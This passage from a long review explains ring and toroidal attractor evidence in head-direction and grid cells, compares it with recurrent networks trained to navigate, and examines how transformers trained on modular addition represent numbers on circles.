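This is moderate evidence. The disturbances were natural fluctuations, not pushes that the researchers applied. Chance variation in spike counts alone would also produce some apparent return, because a moment with unusual counts is usually followed by a more typical one. Chaudhuri and colleagues compared their result with data with the velocities shuffled between points, but shuffling removes this effect along with any true attraction.

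The other half of the prediction is that no angle on the ring should be favoured. Suppose the second equation were dθ/dt = −0.01 sin 4θ. The circle would still attract nearby states, but activity on it would drift towards 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, about 25 times more slowly than it returned to the circle. The recorded states could still form a perfect loop, so the loop's shape alone would not reveal the drift. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that during REM sleep the average change in angle was about the same everywhere on the ring, and that the activity spent about equal time at every angle. These results rule out strongly preferred angles, but not preferences too weak to detect against the random movement of activity around the ring.

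### The ring in sleep

Sleep is also a good test of whether the states persist across conditions, because a sleeping animal gets almost no information about which way it is facing. Peyrache and colleagues had already found that pairs of cells kept their relations to each other in sleep. Chaudhuri and colleagues plotted the whole REM ring together with the waking one and found them almost identical. This is their strongest result, because it shows that the activity stays on the ring with almost no outside cues to hold it there.

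During REM sleep, the angle wandered as in a random walk, and its squared change grew in proportion to time. The rate was 1.1 square radians per second in one mouse and 0.52 and 1.3 in the other two. At 1.1 square radians per second, the angle typically moves about 27 degrees in a fifth of a second.

This was 20 to 50 times more diffusion than a matched ring model produces when each neuron has its own independent noise. Such noise pushes the activity equally in all N dimensions, but only one dimension runs along the ring, so 1/N of the variance moves the angle and the attractor removes the rest. Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that a shared input was pushing the activity along the ring. An input about as strong as the one that updates the angle in a waking mouse would be enough to explain the diffusion. This suggests that a pathway for turning signals exists and stays active in sleep,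 but that is an inference from a model, because nobody recorded the input.

In non-REM sleep, the long-lived loop disappeared and the states spread over a cone-shaped surface. The angle around the cone still represented head direction, and the distance from the tip represented the total firing rate, which rises and falls slowly in this stage of sleep. The waking ring lay around the cone's rim. The activity alternated between small random movements and fast sweeps in one direction, which were about eight times the speed of waking movements and coincided with bursts of electrical rhythm at around 12 Hz.

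The test across conditions is fully met for waking and REM sleep but only partly for non-REM sleep. The same ring model could reproduce the cone if the drive to all its neurons fluctuated strongly, which fits a ring whose bump of activity grows and shrinks. Only two mice had non-REM recordings good enough for this decoding.

*Months-long stability of the head-direction system* followed the same cells in freely moving mice and found that the internal organization of their activity persisted for several months. Each environment had its own fixed alignment between the ring and the outside world, which did not change when the mice visited other places. The Transmitter's *Head direction cells stably orient mice to outside world* contrasts this stability with place cells in the hippocampus, which fire at particular locations but vary much more in their responses over time.

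### Mice without sight or smell

A sleeping mouse also doesn't move, so sleep recordings can't show how well the ring integrates movement. In *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, Asumbisa, Peyrache and Trenholm (2022) instead removed the cues an active mouse uses to tell which way it is facing.

Asumbisa and colleagues found stable head-direction cells in the anterodorsal nucleus of adult mice that an inherited disease had blinded by about one month of age. Turning a visual landmark had no effect on the cells, but turning the uncleaned floor shifted their preferred directions with it, which suggested that the mice were using smell. When the researchers destroyed the neurons in the nose that detect odours, the cells' tuning over a ten-minute session disappeared. Sighted mice that could not smell also lost this tuning in the dark, but switching the lights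 on restored it to normal.

The usual way of identifying head-direction cells no longer worked because the cells had no tuning left. Asumbisa and colleagues instead used a classifier that identifies them by the timing of each cell's own spikes. It found about the same share of head-direction cells as before the loss of smell.

The activity of these cells still formed a ring, but position on the ring no longer matched the direction of the head. Asumbisa and colleagues recalculated the tuning curves separately for each full turn of the head, which took about 25 seconds on average. Within each turn, the cells were as sharply tuned as in normal mice. Their preferred directions drifted together over the session, so averaging over the whole session had blurred their tuning curves.

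This is strong evidence that sight and smell do not create the ring. The mice could still sense their own turns, particularly through the vestibular organs of the inner ear. But those organs signal how fast the head is turning, not which way it points, so their signals can move a bump but cannot specify where it should be.

The recordings also show that the ring integrates turns when nothing corrects it, but too inaccurately to keep a stable direction for ten minutes. The angle on the ring turned less than the mouse did, especially during fast turns, and the speed of the drift was significantly correlated with head movement in only some sessions. Asumbisa and colleagues note that earlier studies found that damage to the vestibular nerve abolishes the tuning of these cells. This suggests that turning signals are necessary, though not sufficient.

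### Where the ring comes from

None of these results shows that the thalamus generates the ring. If each thalamic cell only added up signals from a ring attractor elsewhere, the state of the thalamus would be a copy of that network's state. The copy would also form a loop, keep its shape in REM sleep and drift as a whole when the cues are gone, and disturbances would vanish from it too. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the dynamics were confined to the anterior thalamus or depended on other areas.

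Other evidence suggests that the thalamus does inherit the ring. *Role of the lateral mammillary nucleus in the rat head direction circuit* (1998) found that the direction signal in this small nucleus, which sends its output to the anterior thalamus, runs about 15 to 20 milliseconds ahead of the thalamic signal. After lesions to the nucleus on both sides of the brain, the thalamic cells lost their directional tuning at once and never regained it. The thalamus therefore needs this input, though the mammillary nucleus might itself be passing on a signal from elsewhere.

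Most models place the ring attractor in the connections between the mammillary nucleus and the dorsal tegmental nucleus. These models require some cells that respond to direction alone and others that respond to both direction and turning speed, like the fly's shift neurons. Taube, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *The head-direction signal is generated from two types of head direction cells*, found both types in both nuclei in female rats. Head-direction cells in the anterodorsal thalamus were rarely sensitive to turning speed. Both nuclei therefore contain the cell types the models require, but the recordings do not show how these cells are connected.

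Khona and Fiete describe an experiment that would help locate the attractor. Researchers would force the activity in one area to a new angle and then stop. If the area generates the ring, or feeds into the network that does, the new angle should persist. If the area only receives a copy, it should return to the angle held elsewhere. Kim and colleagues did something similar in the fly when they used light to create a bump, but none of the rodent studies above moved the angle this way.

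### Inhibitory cells that share the ring

In the postsubiculum, the direction signal also reaches fast-spiking cells, which belong to the largest class of inhibitory neurons in the cortex. Duszkiewicz, Orhan and colleagues (2024), in *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, recorded 427 of these cells there, along with 1,602 head-direction cells. Many of the fast-spiking cells had tuning curves with two or three peaks, rather than the single peak of a compass cell. One might fire for two opposite directions, and another for three directions 120 degrees apart. These curves are close to single Fourier components, so wave-like units exist in brains as well as in artificial networks.

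Duszkiewicz and colleagues decoded an angle from the ring formed by head-direction cell activity during REM sleep and plotted the firing of the fast-spiking cells against it. These cells' waking tuning curves reappeared even though the angle no longer corresponded to anything outside the brain, so their firing is tied to the same ring as that of the head-direction cells.

Random connections can explain their odd tuning. Suppose a fast-spiking cell adds up the output of N head-direction cells that have the same tuning curve f and evenly spaced preferred directions φₙ, with connection strengths wₙ. The squared size of component k in its own tuning curve is then

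fₖ² × [(Σₙ wₙ cos kφₙ)² + (Σₙ wₙ sin kφₙ)²].

If the strengths vary independently with standard deviation s, the bracket averages Ns² for each k from 1 to N − 1. A cell may by chance have a large second or third component, but across many cells the mixture of frequencies is the same as in the inputs. If all the strengths are equal, the bracket is zero and the cell has no preferred direction.

Duszkiewicz and colleagues found that the average mixture of frequencies in fast-spiking cells matched that of nearby head-direction cells but not that of the thalamic cells, whose broader tuning has less power at high frequencies. Estimates from spike timing also suggested that connections from local head-direction cells to fast-spiking cells vary widely in strength, as the explanation requires.

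They then used light to switch off an inhibitory input to the anterodorsal nucleus, which raised the firing of its head-direction cells. In the postsubiculum, the tuning curves of head-direction cells grew proportionally, rising most at their peaks, while those of fast-spiking cells rose by about the same amount in every direction. The thalamus therefore excites fast-spiking cells without giving them a preferred direction, and their tuning must come from nearby cells in the postsubiculum. The proportional growth in the head-direction cells indicates that they do receive directional input from the thalamus. The experiment does not show whether the postsubiculum can sustain a ring of its own.

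### Irregular cells and hidden symmetry

The classical ring model predicts that all head-direction cells have the same tuning curve, shifted to different preferred directions. In mice, the tuning curves differ considerably from cell to cell, and the connections between cells are probably irregular too. Either kind of variation could seem to rule out the symmetry that a ring attractor needs.

A ring attractor can still work if its wiring is irregular. Suppose a neuron in a perfect ring excites neurons A and B with strength 1 each, and two copies replace it. The copies receive the same inputs as the original, so they always fire together. If they excite A with strengths 0.9 and 0.1, and B with strengths 0.3 and 0.7, A and B receive exactly the same input as before. The network therefore behaves the same, although its wiring no longer looks symmetrical.

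Differences in tuning are harder to explain, because the two copies still have the same tuning curve. *Symmetries and Continuous Attractors in Disordered Neural Circuits* (Clark, Abbott and Sompolinsky, 2025) describes recurrent networks built directly from the measured tuning curves of mouse head-direction cells. These networks behaved almost like continuous attractors despite their irregular units. Clark and colleagues then devised a statistical procedure that generates tuning curves with the same kinds of irregularity, which let them analyse very large networks mathematically. As the number of neurons grows, these networks become equivalent to the classical ring.

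The networks' weights look disordered, but the symmetry is still present in their eigenvalues, which include the matching eigenvalues found in a regular ring. Clark and colleagues suggest looking for these matching eigenvalues in maps of real connections. Their model shows that a mouse could have a ring attractor made of cells this irregular, and a wiring map of the mammillary and tegmental nuclei could show whether it does.

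## Grid cells and recurrent networks trained to navigate

Rats and mice represent position partly with cells whose activity repeats at regular intervals, even though position on a floor, unlike head direction, does not wrap around. Hafting and colleagues discovered these grid cells in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that sends signals to the hippocampus. As the animal walks around, a grid cell fires at many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor.

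Grid cells come in groups called modules. The lattices of the cells in one module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the floor evenly. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a review of theories about grid cells, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) note that an animal has only a handful of modules, each with its own lattice and thousands of cells.

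### Why a module's states form a torus

Two places one lattice step apart produce the same activity in a module. Let **a** and **b** be two lattice steps, 60 degrees apart, and write the animal's position as u**a** + v**b**. Only the fractional parts of u and v affect the module. Each fraction returns to zero when it reaches 1, so each behaves like an angle. If the spacing is 50 cm and a rat walks 120 cm along **a**, u increases by 2.4, and the module goes through two full cycles and 0.4 of a third.

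Two coordinates that wrap around form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* notes that each grid module therefore spans a torus. Joining the opposite sides of a rhombus-shaped tile of the lattice makes a torus.

In the two-dimensional version of the ring attractor, the cells lie on an imaginary sheet whose opposite edges join, and the animal's movement pushes a bump of activity across the sheet. The entorhinal cortex also contains cells that fire on a lattice but only when the animal faces a particular direction. In the models, these cells shift the bump, as the fly's shift neurons do. According to Dorrell and Whittington, connections estimated from spike timing match the displaced pattern that the models require.

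### The torus in recordings

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, 2022) recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and found six modules among them. Their main analysis excluded cells with strong direction tuning, leaving 65 to 149 cells per module in the recordings made while the rats foraged in an open box.

They reduced each module's activity to six dimensions and applied persistent cohomology, which is closely related to persistent homology. The method grows a ball around every data point. Holes appear as the balls overlap and vanish as the balls fill the space, and a hole that lasts over a wide range of ball sizes probably reflects the real shape of the data. A torus should give one connected piece, one enclosed cavity and two loops, one around the tube and one around the central hole. All six modules showed this pattern, and each of these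 features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

A torus in a foraging rat is weak evidence for an attractor, as the ring was, because any population with evenly shifted copies of one lattice will trace a torus. Tests across conditions are more informative. On a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, the lattices of individual cells became distorted, but the population activity still traced a torus. Each cell also kept roughly the same position on the torus, shifting by an average of 31.5 degrees between the two environments, compared with 135.8 degrees in shuffled data. In most modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's location did, much as position on the ring did better than measured head direction for mouse head-direction cells.

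The torus also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module that lacked it in both stages had only 72 cells, which may have been too few. A second module lacked it only in slow-wave sleep, and there the torus reappeared when Gardner and colleagues analysed just the 69 cells that fired in bursts. They had sorted the cells by spike timing, not by how well they fitted a torus, so this is reasonable evidence for a torus in that module, though weaker than finding one using all its cells.

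The results from sleep favour an attractor over feedforward models, in which grid cells build their lattices from inputs such as the hippocampus's place cells. The relations between place cells change between environments and in sleep, so if grid cells only inherited their pattern, the relations between grid cells should change too. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports that the torus also appears in mice running on a wheel, and that activity moves across it although the mouse stays in one place.

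The torus doesn't show how the cells are connected, however. In *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024) simulated grid cells that learned from place-like inputs and were connected as either a torus or a ring. The activity had the loops and cavity of a torus in 76 of 100 simulations with toroidal wiring and in 82 of 100 with ring wiring. The inputs in these simulations carried the animal's position, which a sleeping rat doesn't get from its senses. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that neural oscillations also play a key role in making the torus appear.

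### How several modules identify one position

A single module cannot identify which tile of the lattice an animal is on, but several modules with different spacings can do so together, just as several remainders can together identify a number.

Suppose that positions along a corridor are whole numbers, and that three modules repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions. At position 23, the modules hold the remainders 2, 3 and 3. If another position gave the same three remainders, its distance from 23 would have to be a multiple of 3, 4 and 5, and therefore of 60. So the modules distinguish 60 positions, from 0 to 59. If the remainders are a, b and c, the position is the remainder of

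40a + 45b + 36c

after division by 60. The number 40 appears because it is a multiple of 4 and 5 but leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and 45 and 36 do the same for the other two modules. For position 23, the sum is 80 + 135 + 108 = 323, which leaves 23.

This code uses one cell for each remainder, so it needs 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 cells, whereas a code with one cell for each position would need 60. Adding a fourth module with period 7 would bring the total to 19 cells and 420 positions. Transformers trained on modular addition also combine several frequencies.

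Each module can update for movement without information from the others. After one step forward, every module advances by one, so the remainders 2, 3 and 3 become 0, 0 and 4, which represent position 24. Dorrell and Whittington contrast this with cells that fire at several irregular places. Such cells can also give every position its own combination, but the network would have to learn separately which combination follows which.

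The cost is sensitivity to noise, as the table shows for an animal at position 23.

| Change | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Decoded position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| All modules move on by one | 0 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Only the period-3 module moves on | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the period-4 module moves on | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Only the period-5 module moves on | 2 | 3 | 4 | 59 |

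If all the modules slip together, the error is one position, but if only one module slips, the error can be more than half the corridor.

Using only positions 0 to 11 gives some protection against errors, because any two of these positions differ in at least two remainders. Positions that agree in two remainders lie at least 12 apart. For example, if the animal is at position 7, with remainders 1, 3 and 2, and the period-5 module slips to 3, the remainders give position 43. That is outside the range, so a reader of the code can detect the error. To correct it reliably, the code would need more modules or a shorter range.

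The spacings of real modules are not whole numbers, and the animal's position varies continuously, so the usable range depends on how precisely the brain can read each module's state. Early experiments suggested that each spacing is about 1.4 to 1.7 times the next smaller one, but Dorrell and Whittington say it is unclear whether a constant ratio fits the data.

In darkness, an animal's estimate of its position can go wrong, but its grid modules seem mostly to stay consistent with one another, which makes the error less harmful. Wen, Sorscher and colleagues (2024), in *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments*, recorded more than 15,000 grid cells in mice running along virtual tracks. Without landmarks, the bump's path across the torus gradually changed direction, and the change grew as the square root of the distance run, as in a random walk. But when they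 recorded several modules at once, the bumps drifted together. When they added visual landmarks, the bump took a straighter path and made a whole number of turns around the torus on each lap.

### Networks trained to track direction

Researchers have also trained artificial recurrent networks to navigate. These networks can have true attractors, and researchers can inspect every connection. Training starts from random connections and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error in the network's output. If a trained network resembles a brain circuit, the task itself may favour that design.

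In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network of 100 units to track a heading θ. The network received the sine and cosine of the starting direction, then the turning speed at each moment for 12.5 seconds. It had to output sin θ and cos θ throughout, with a penalty for high firing rates.

After training, 12 units were silent. The other 88 fell into groups that resemble cells in flies and rodents. Compass units responded to direction but hardly to turning speed. Shifter units responded to both, with one group more active in clockwise turns and the other in anticlockwise turns. Compass units excited others with similar preferred directions and inhibited those with opposite ones. Each shifter unit excited compass units whose preferred directions were shifted from its own, in the turning direction that made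 it more active.

Cueva and colleagues then cut connections during a run. With no turning, cutting the output of the compass units destroyed the bump, and a bump formed again without outside input when they restored the connections. Cutting the output of the clockwise shifters made the bump rotate anticlockwise. When they silenced both groups of shifters, the bump stayed still. The two groups had therefore been pushing the bump equally in opposite directions, as in the standard model of the fly. In noisy runs without turning, the network could hold an angle, and its states formed a ring that lay mostly in two dimensions. Further analysis gave evidence of attractor dynamics.

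The circle is unsurprising because sin θ and cos θ were the training targets. The division of labour and the wiring are better evidence, since the targets didn't specify them. Even so, the comparison with brains was mostly qualitative. Each shifter unit reached several compass units, whereas the fly's connections are closer to one-to-one. The shifters also inhibited compass units on the trailing side, which nobody had observed in the fly. The mixture of units also depended on the turning speeds used in training, with more compass units after slow turns and more shifters after fast ones.

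A network can also learn a circular representation without learning to keep its state on the circle. *A minimalistic representation model for head direction system* builds rotation symmetry into training, and the learned codes form a clear ring. Errors still accumulated over 20 steps unless the researchers repeatedly decoded the angle and replaced the network's state with the clean code for that angle.

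### Networks trained to track position

Many researchers think that grid cells serve path integration. The most precise evidence comes from mice with a genetic change that disrupted their grid cells but left other spatial cells intact. These mice were worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington at first called such evidence strong and specific, but agreed to moderate the claim after reviewers for *eLife* objected that other interpretations remain possible.

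If path integration explains grid cells, networks trained to path-integrate might develop grid cells too. In 2018, Cueva and Wei reported lattices in such networks, although many were square, and that year Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in a larger network. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, re-examined Banino's units and found that they scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise. Banino's network also failed to track position beyond the walls of its training arena.

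Sorscher and colleagues trained a simpler network to output the activity of a set of place cells from the velocity of a simulated animal. Many units developed clear hexagonal lattices when their activity could not be negative and each target place cell's response had a central peak surrounded by a ring of suppression.

In their theory, the similarity between the targets for two positions depends only on the distance between them, so the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are waves, as for the circulant matrices described earlier. The network does best to represent the waves with the largest eigenvalues. In one dimension, suppose that the similarity at distance d is exp(−d²/2) − ½ exp(−d²/8), a narrow peak minus a broader one. The strength of a wave with frequency k is then proportional to

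exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²).

This is zero at k = 0 and highest at k ≈ 0.96, a wavelength of about 6.5 times the width of the narrow peak. Without the second term, the strength would be highest at k = 0, where there is no repetition.

In two dimensions, waves of the best frequency can run in any direction. Three waves oriented 60 degrees apart add up to a hexagonal lattice, and two at right angles add up to a square one. The requirement that activity be nonnegative helps select between them. If each wave runs from −1 to 1, the hexagonal sum runs from −1.5 to 3 and the square sum from −2 to 2. The hexagonal pattern therefore needs a smaller upward shift to remove its negative values, and has higher peaks.

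### The objection and the replies

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that the lattices came from the choice of targets rather than from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, training methods and forms of output. Most learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few developed anything like a grid cell, even though a network needed only one unit with a high enough score to qualify.

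Whether the networks developed lattices depended on the output they were trained to produce. Lattices appeared with a particular version of the peak-and-surround target, but not when the target was plain coordinates or the activity of place cells with simple bell-shaped tuning. Real place cells don't have the ring of suppression found in the peak-and-surround target, and they vary in the size and number of their firing fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied the targets in a similar way, the networks tracked position just as accurately, but the lattices disappeared.

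The targets also determined the grid spacing. In the one-dimensional example above, doubling both widths doubles the wavelength, and in the trained networks, wider targets produced more widely spaced lattices. The models therefore do not predict the spacings found in brains. Almost every network also had only one module, and a single module cannot provide the remainder code that would make grid cells useful over long distances.

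Sorscher's group published a reply in 2022. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), the group maintained that their theory already covered these results, that lattices were robust to the width of the targets, and that bell-shaped targets could produce lattices under the right settings. Sorscher's group also released new code that produced square lattices.

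Schaeffer and colleagues examined that code and found that the lattices depended on a high rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With little or no dropout, the lattices vanished but the network still tracked position. They also noted that the reply had varied the target width only from 11 to 13 cm. Over a range of 8 to 20 cm, the lattices were sensitive to width, even in networks as large as Sorscher's. The critics have the better evidence on these points, although Sorscher and colleagues did list the need for a surround among their main findings.

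Dorrell and Whittington offer a different defence, arguing that sensitivity to settings does not invalidate the models because a brain might use the settings that work. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem, but they also find that path integration helps produce realistic grid cells. When a network only has to encode position, its hexagonal lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, unlike in the brain. When it also has to path-integrate, the lattices line up as they do in a real module. Other networks, with different constraints and no place-cell targets, have produced several modules. So path integration may be one of several conditions that together lead to grid cells, though it is not enough by itself.

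Another difficulty is that a network may develop grid units without relying on them. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, removed units from a trained network and found that path integration depended on units with striped firing patterns, not on the grid units. Dorrell and Whittington cite Chu and colleagues' explanation that the network splits the problem into separate directions and uses a ring attractor for each. In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025), a network path-integrated without any grid units.

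### When "training produced it too" is good evidence

The dispute matters for any argument that a brain and an artificial network share a representation because they solve the same problem. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete point out that different training objectives can lead to the same solution and that one objective can have many solutions. A match between network and brain therefore doesn't identify the brain's objective, and training a network on that objective may not produce a match.

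Such an argument is stronger when researchers did not build the pattern into the training target. The feedforward networks that Sorscher and colleagues tested never received a velocity signal, yet they learned hexagonal lattices from the same kind of target, so the lattices alone are not evidence about path integration. The argument must also account for networks that lack the pattern. If thousands of networks solve the task without it, the task does not require it, however closely one successful network resembles the brain. Finally, disrupting the pattern should impair the network's performance. This happened in the head-direction network of Cueva and colleagues, but not when Schøyen and colleagues removed grid units from theirs.

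Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete expect that networks and brains will often share the few variables a task requires, because neither could solve it without them. They expect individual units to match only if the model includes further biological constraints, because the same variables can be spread across units in many different ways. By this reasoning, a task that requires an angle can explain why two systems both represent an angle, but not why their units have the same tuning curves.

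## Transformers trained on modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. For example, 3 plus 5 modulo 7 is 1, because the ordinary sum, 8, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Researchers can train a small transformer on this task alone and study every weight, so they can follow a circular code from input to answer. They do not build the circle into the network. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol with its own vector of adjustable values, called its embedding, and nothing in the input marks 4 as the number after 3.

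### Grokking and the trigonometric algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 feedforward neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did poorly on the others, so it had only memorized its examples. Its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization, which Power and colleagues first described in 2022, is called grokking.

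Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It uses angles wa and wb, where w = 360k/113 degrees and the whole number k is the frequency. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, for a few frequencies.
2. Attention and the feedforward network combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
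   cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
   sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score
   cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc,
   and add up the scores from all the frequencies.

Adding 113 to the sum turns the angle through k full circles, back to the same position, so the network needs no separate step to reduce the sum modulo 113. The score from each frequency is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise.

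Modulo 7, the angle for each number at frequency 1 is a multiple of 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. Their sum is 411.4 degrees, which is the same direction as 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. In step 2, the cosine of the sum is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and the sine is 0.78. The table shows the score for each answer.

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
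|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but the neighbouring answers 0 and 2 come close. Each frequency places the numbers around the circle in a different order, so different wrong answers come close at each frequency. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores −0.5.

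A single frequency separates 113 possible answers much less clearly, since the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

### Evidence from removing frequencies

Several measurements support this account. The embedding had substantial weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights from the feedforward neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of the terms cos w(a + b − c) accounted for 95% of the variance in the final scores.

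To test whether the periodic patterns were a by-product of some other method, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, the error that training reduces. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, and the intact network's loss was about 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The researchers also kept only the ten directions of neuron activity that feed the ten output patterns, which halved the loss. Removing those ten directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

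This is strong evidence because it shows that these components are necessary and sufficient for the task. The description of individual neurons is slightly less complete. A single-frequency formula fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

Nanda and colleagues used the same method to explain much of what happens during grokking. They tested earlier versions of the network with only the five frequencies, and then with everything except them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built up the trigonometric algorithm, but its test loss hardly changed because memorized answers still interfered. Over the next 4,600 passes, the memorized answers disappeared and test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues attribute this last phase to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly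 at each training step. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar restraint. When they had enough training data, the networks generalized without a delay.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) found hidden progress of this kind in simpler networks that added modulo 31. In all 20 runs, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. The share of the neurons' activity that depended only on a + b grew from about 2% to 12% over the same period. They used an unusual training rule whose steps have a fixed length even when the gradient is small, so the runs show that such progress is possible but not how common it is.

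### The Clock and the Pizza

The identities in step 2 multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information it copies by a weight that can depend on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what a network learns without this ability. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. They concluded that a typical network with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they called the Clock. The typical network with constant attention also had circular embeddings but used an algorithm they called the Pizza.

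The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the points for a and b, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. Modulo 7, for example, the pairs 0 + 1, 2 + 6, 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 all give 1. At frequency 1, their midpoints lie on a line at 25.7 degrees. Their positions along it are 0.90, 0.22, −0.62 and −1, with negative positions on the opposite side of the centre from positive ones. To find the answer, the network has to identify the line regardless of which side the midpoint is on.

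Absolute values make this possible, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which is the same for opposite directions. They are also easy to build from ordinary feedforward neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. The resulting score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

The Clock score lacks the first factor. In the Pizza score, this factor is small when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Other frequencies can compensate, since they place the same two numbers at different angles.

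Zhong and colleagues checked this by keeping only some of the circles in the embedding. With one circle, the network with constant attention got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy was zero for particular values of a − b. With three circles it got 91.4%. Adding three more, which worked best for the pairs on which the first three worked poorly, raised this to 100%. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to reach 100%. For single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

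They also trained networks with mixtures of ordinary and constant attention. As the share of ordinary attention grew, the networks changed from Pizza-like to Clock-like behaviour, and wider networks needed a larger share to change. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

Many transformers reached perfect test accuracy without clean circles in their embeddings. Among those with perfect accuracy, the embedding's four main directions were almost pure waves in 34% of one-layer transformers and in 6% to 12% of transformers with two to four layers. This criterion is strict, because a main direction that mixes two frequencies fails it even if the embedding is made of circles. But Zhong and colleagues also found embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, so training on modular addition does not always produce a circle.

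### The disc shared by both designs

The conclusion that these networks use different algorithms is now in dispute. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, grouped the neurons by frequency and studied the activity of each group as a whole. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that the input to a neuron in the first feedforward layer is close to

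cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are phases that differ from neuron to neuron. If each neuron has the same phase for both numbers, so that ψ = φ, the input equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The two brackets are the same for every neuron in the group, so the neurons' inputs depend on only two numbers, and the table of inputs for all pairs has rank 2. These numbers are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint. The midpoints of all pairs are scattered across a disc.

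If φ and ψ vary independently, the inputs depend on four numbers (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb), and the table has rank 4. The points then lie on a torus, as the states of a grid-cell module do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions about the phases, the first layer has either the disc or the torus, so it cannot have the circle that the Clock requires, on which position depends only on a + b.

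They compared the two kinds of transformer with two simpler designs that have no attention. One adds the embeddings of a and b, and the other concatenates them. In the concatenating design, a group's inputs varied about equally along four directions, as a torus requires. In example groups from the other three designs, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. The example transformers were two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza, and both had the disc.

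To see whether this was typical, they trained hundreds of networks and found the pair of inputs that activated each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases responds most when a and b are close together on its circle. Most neurons in both kinds of transformer behaved this way, and the distribution of most-activating pairs was nearly the same in both.

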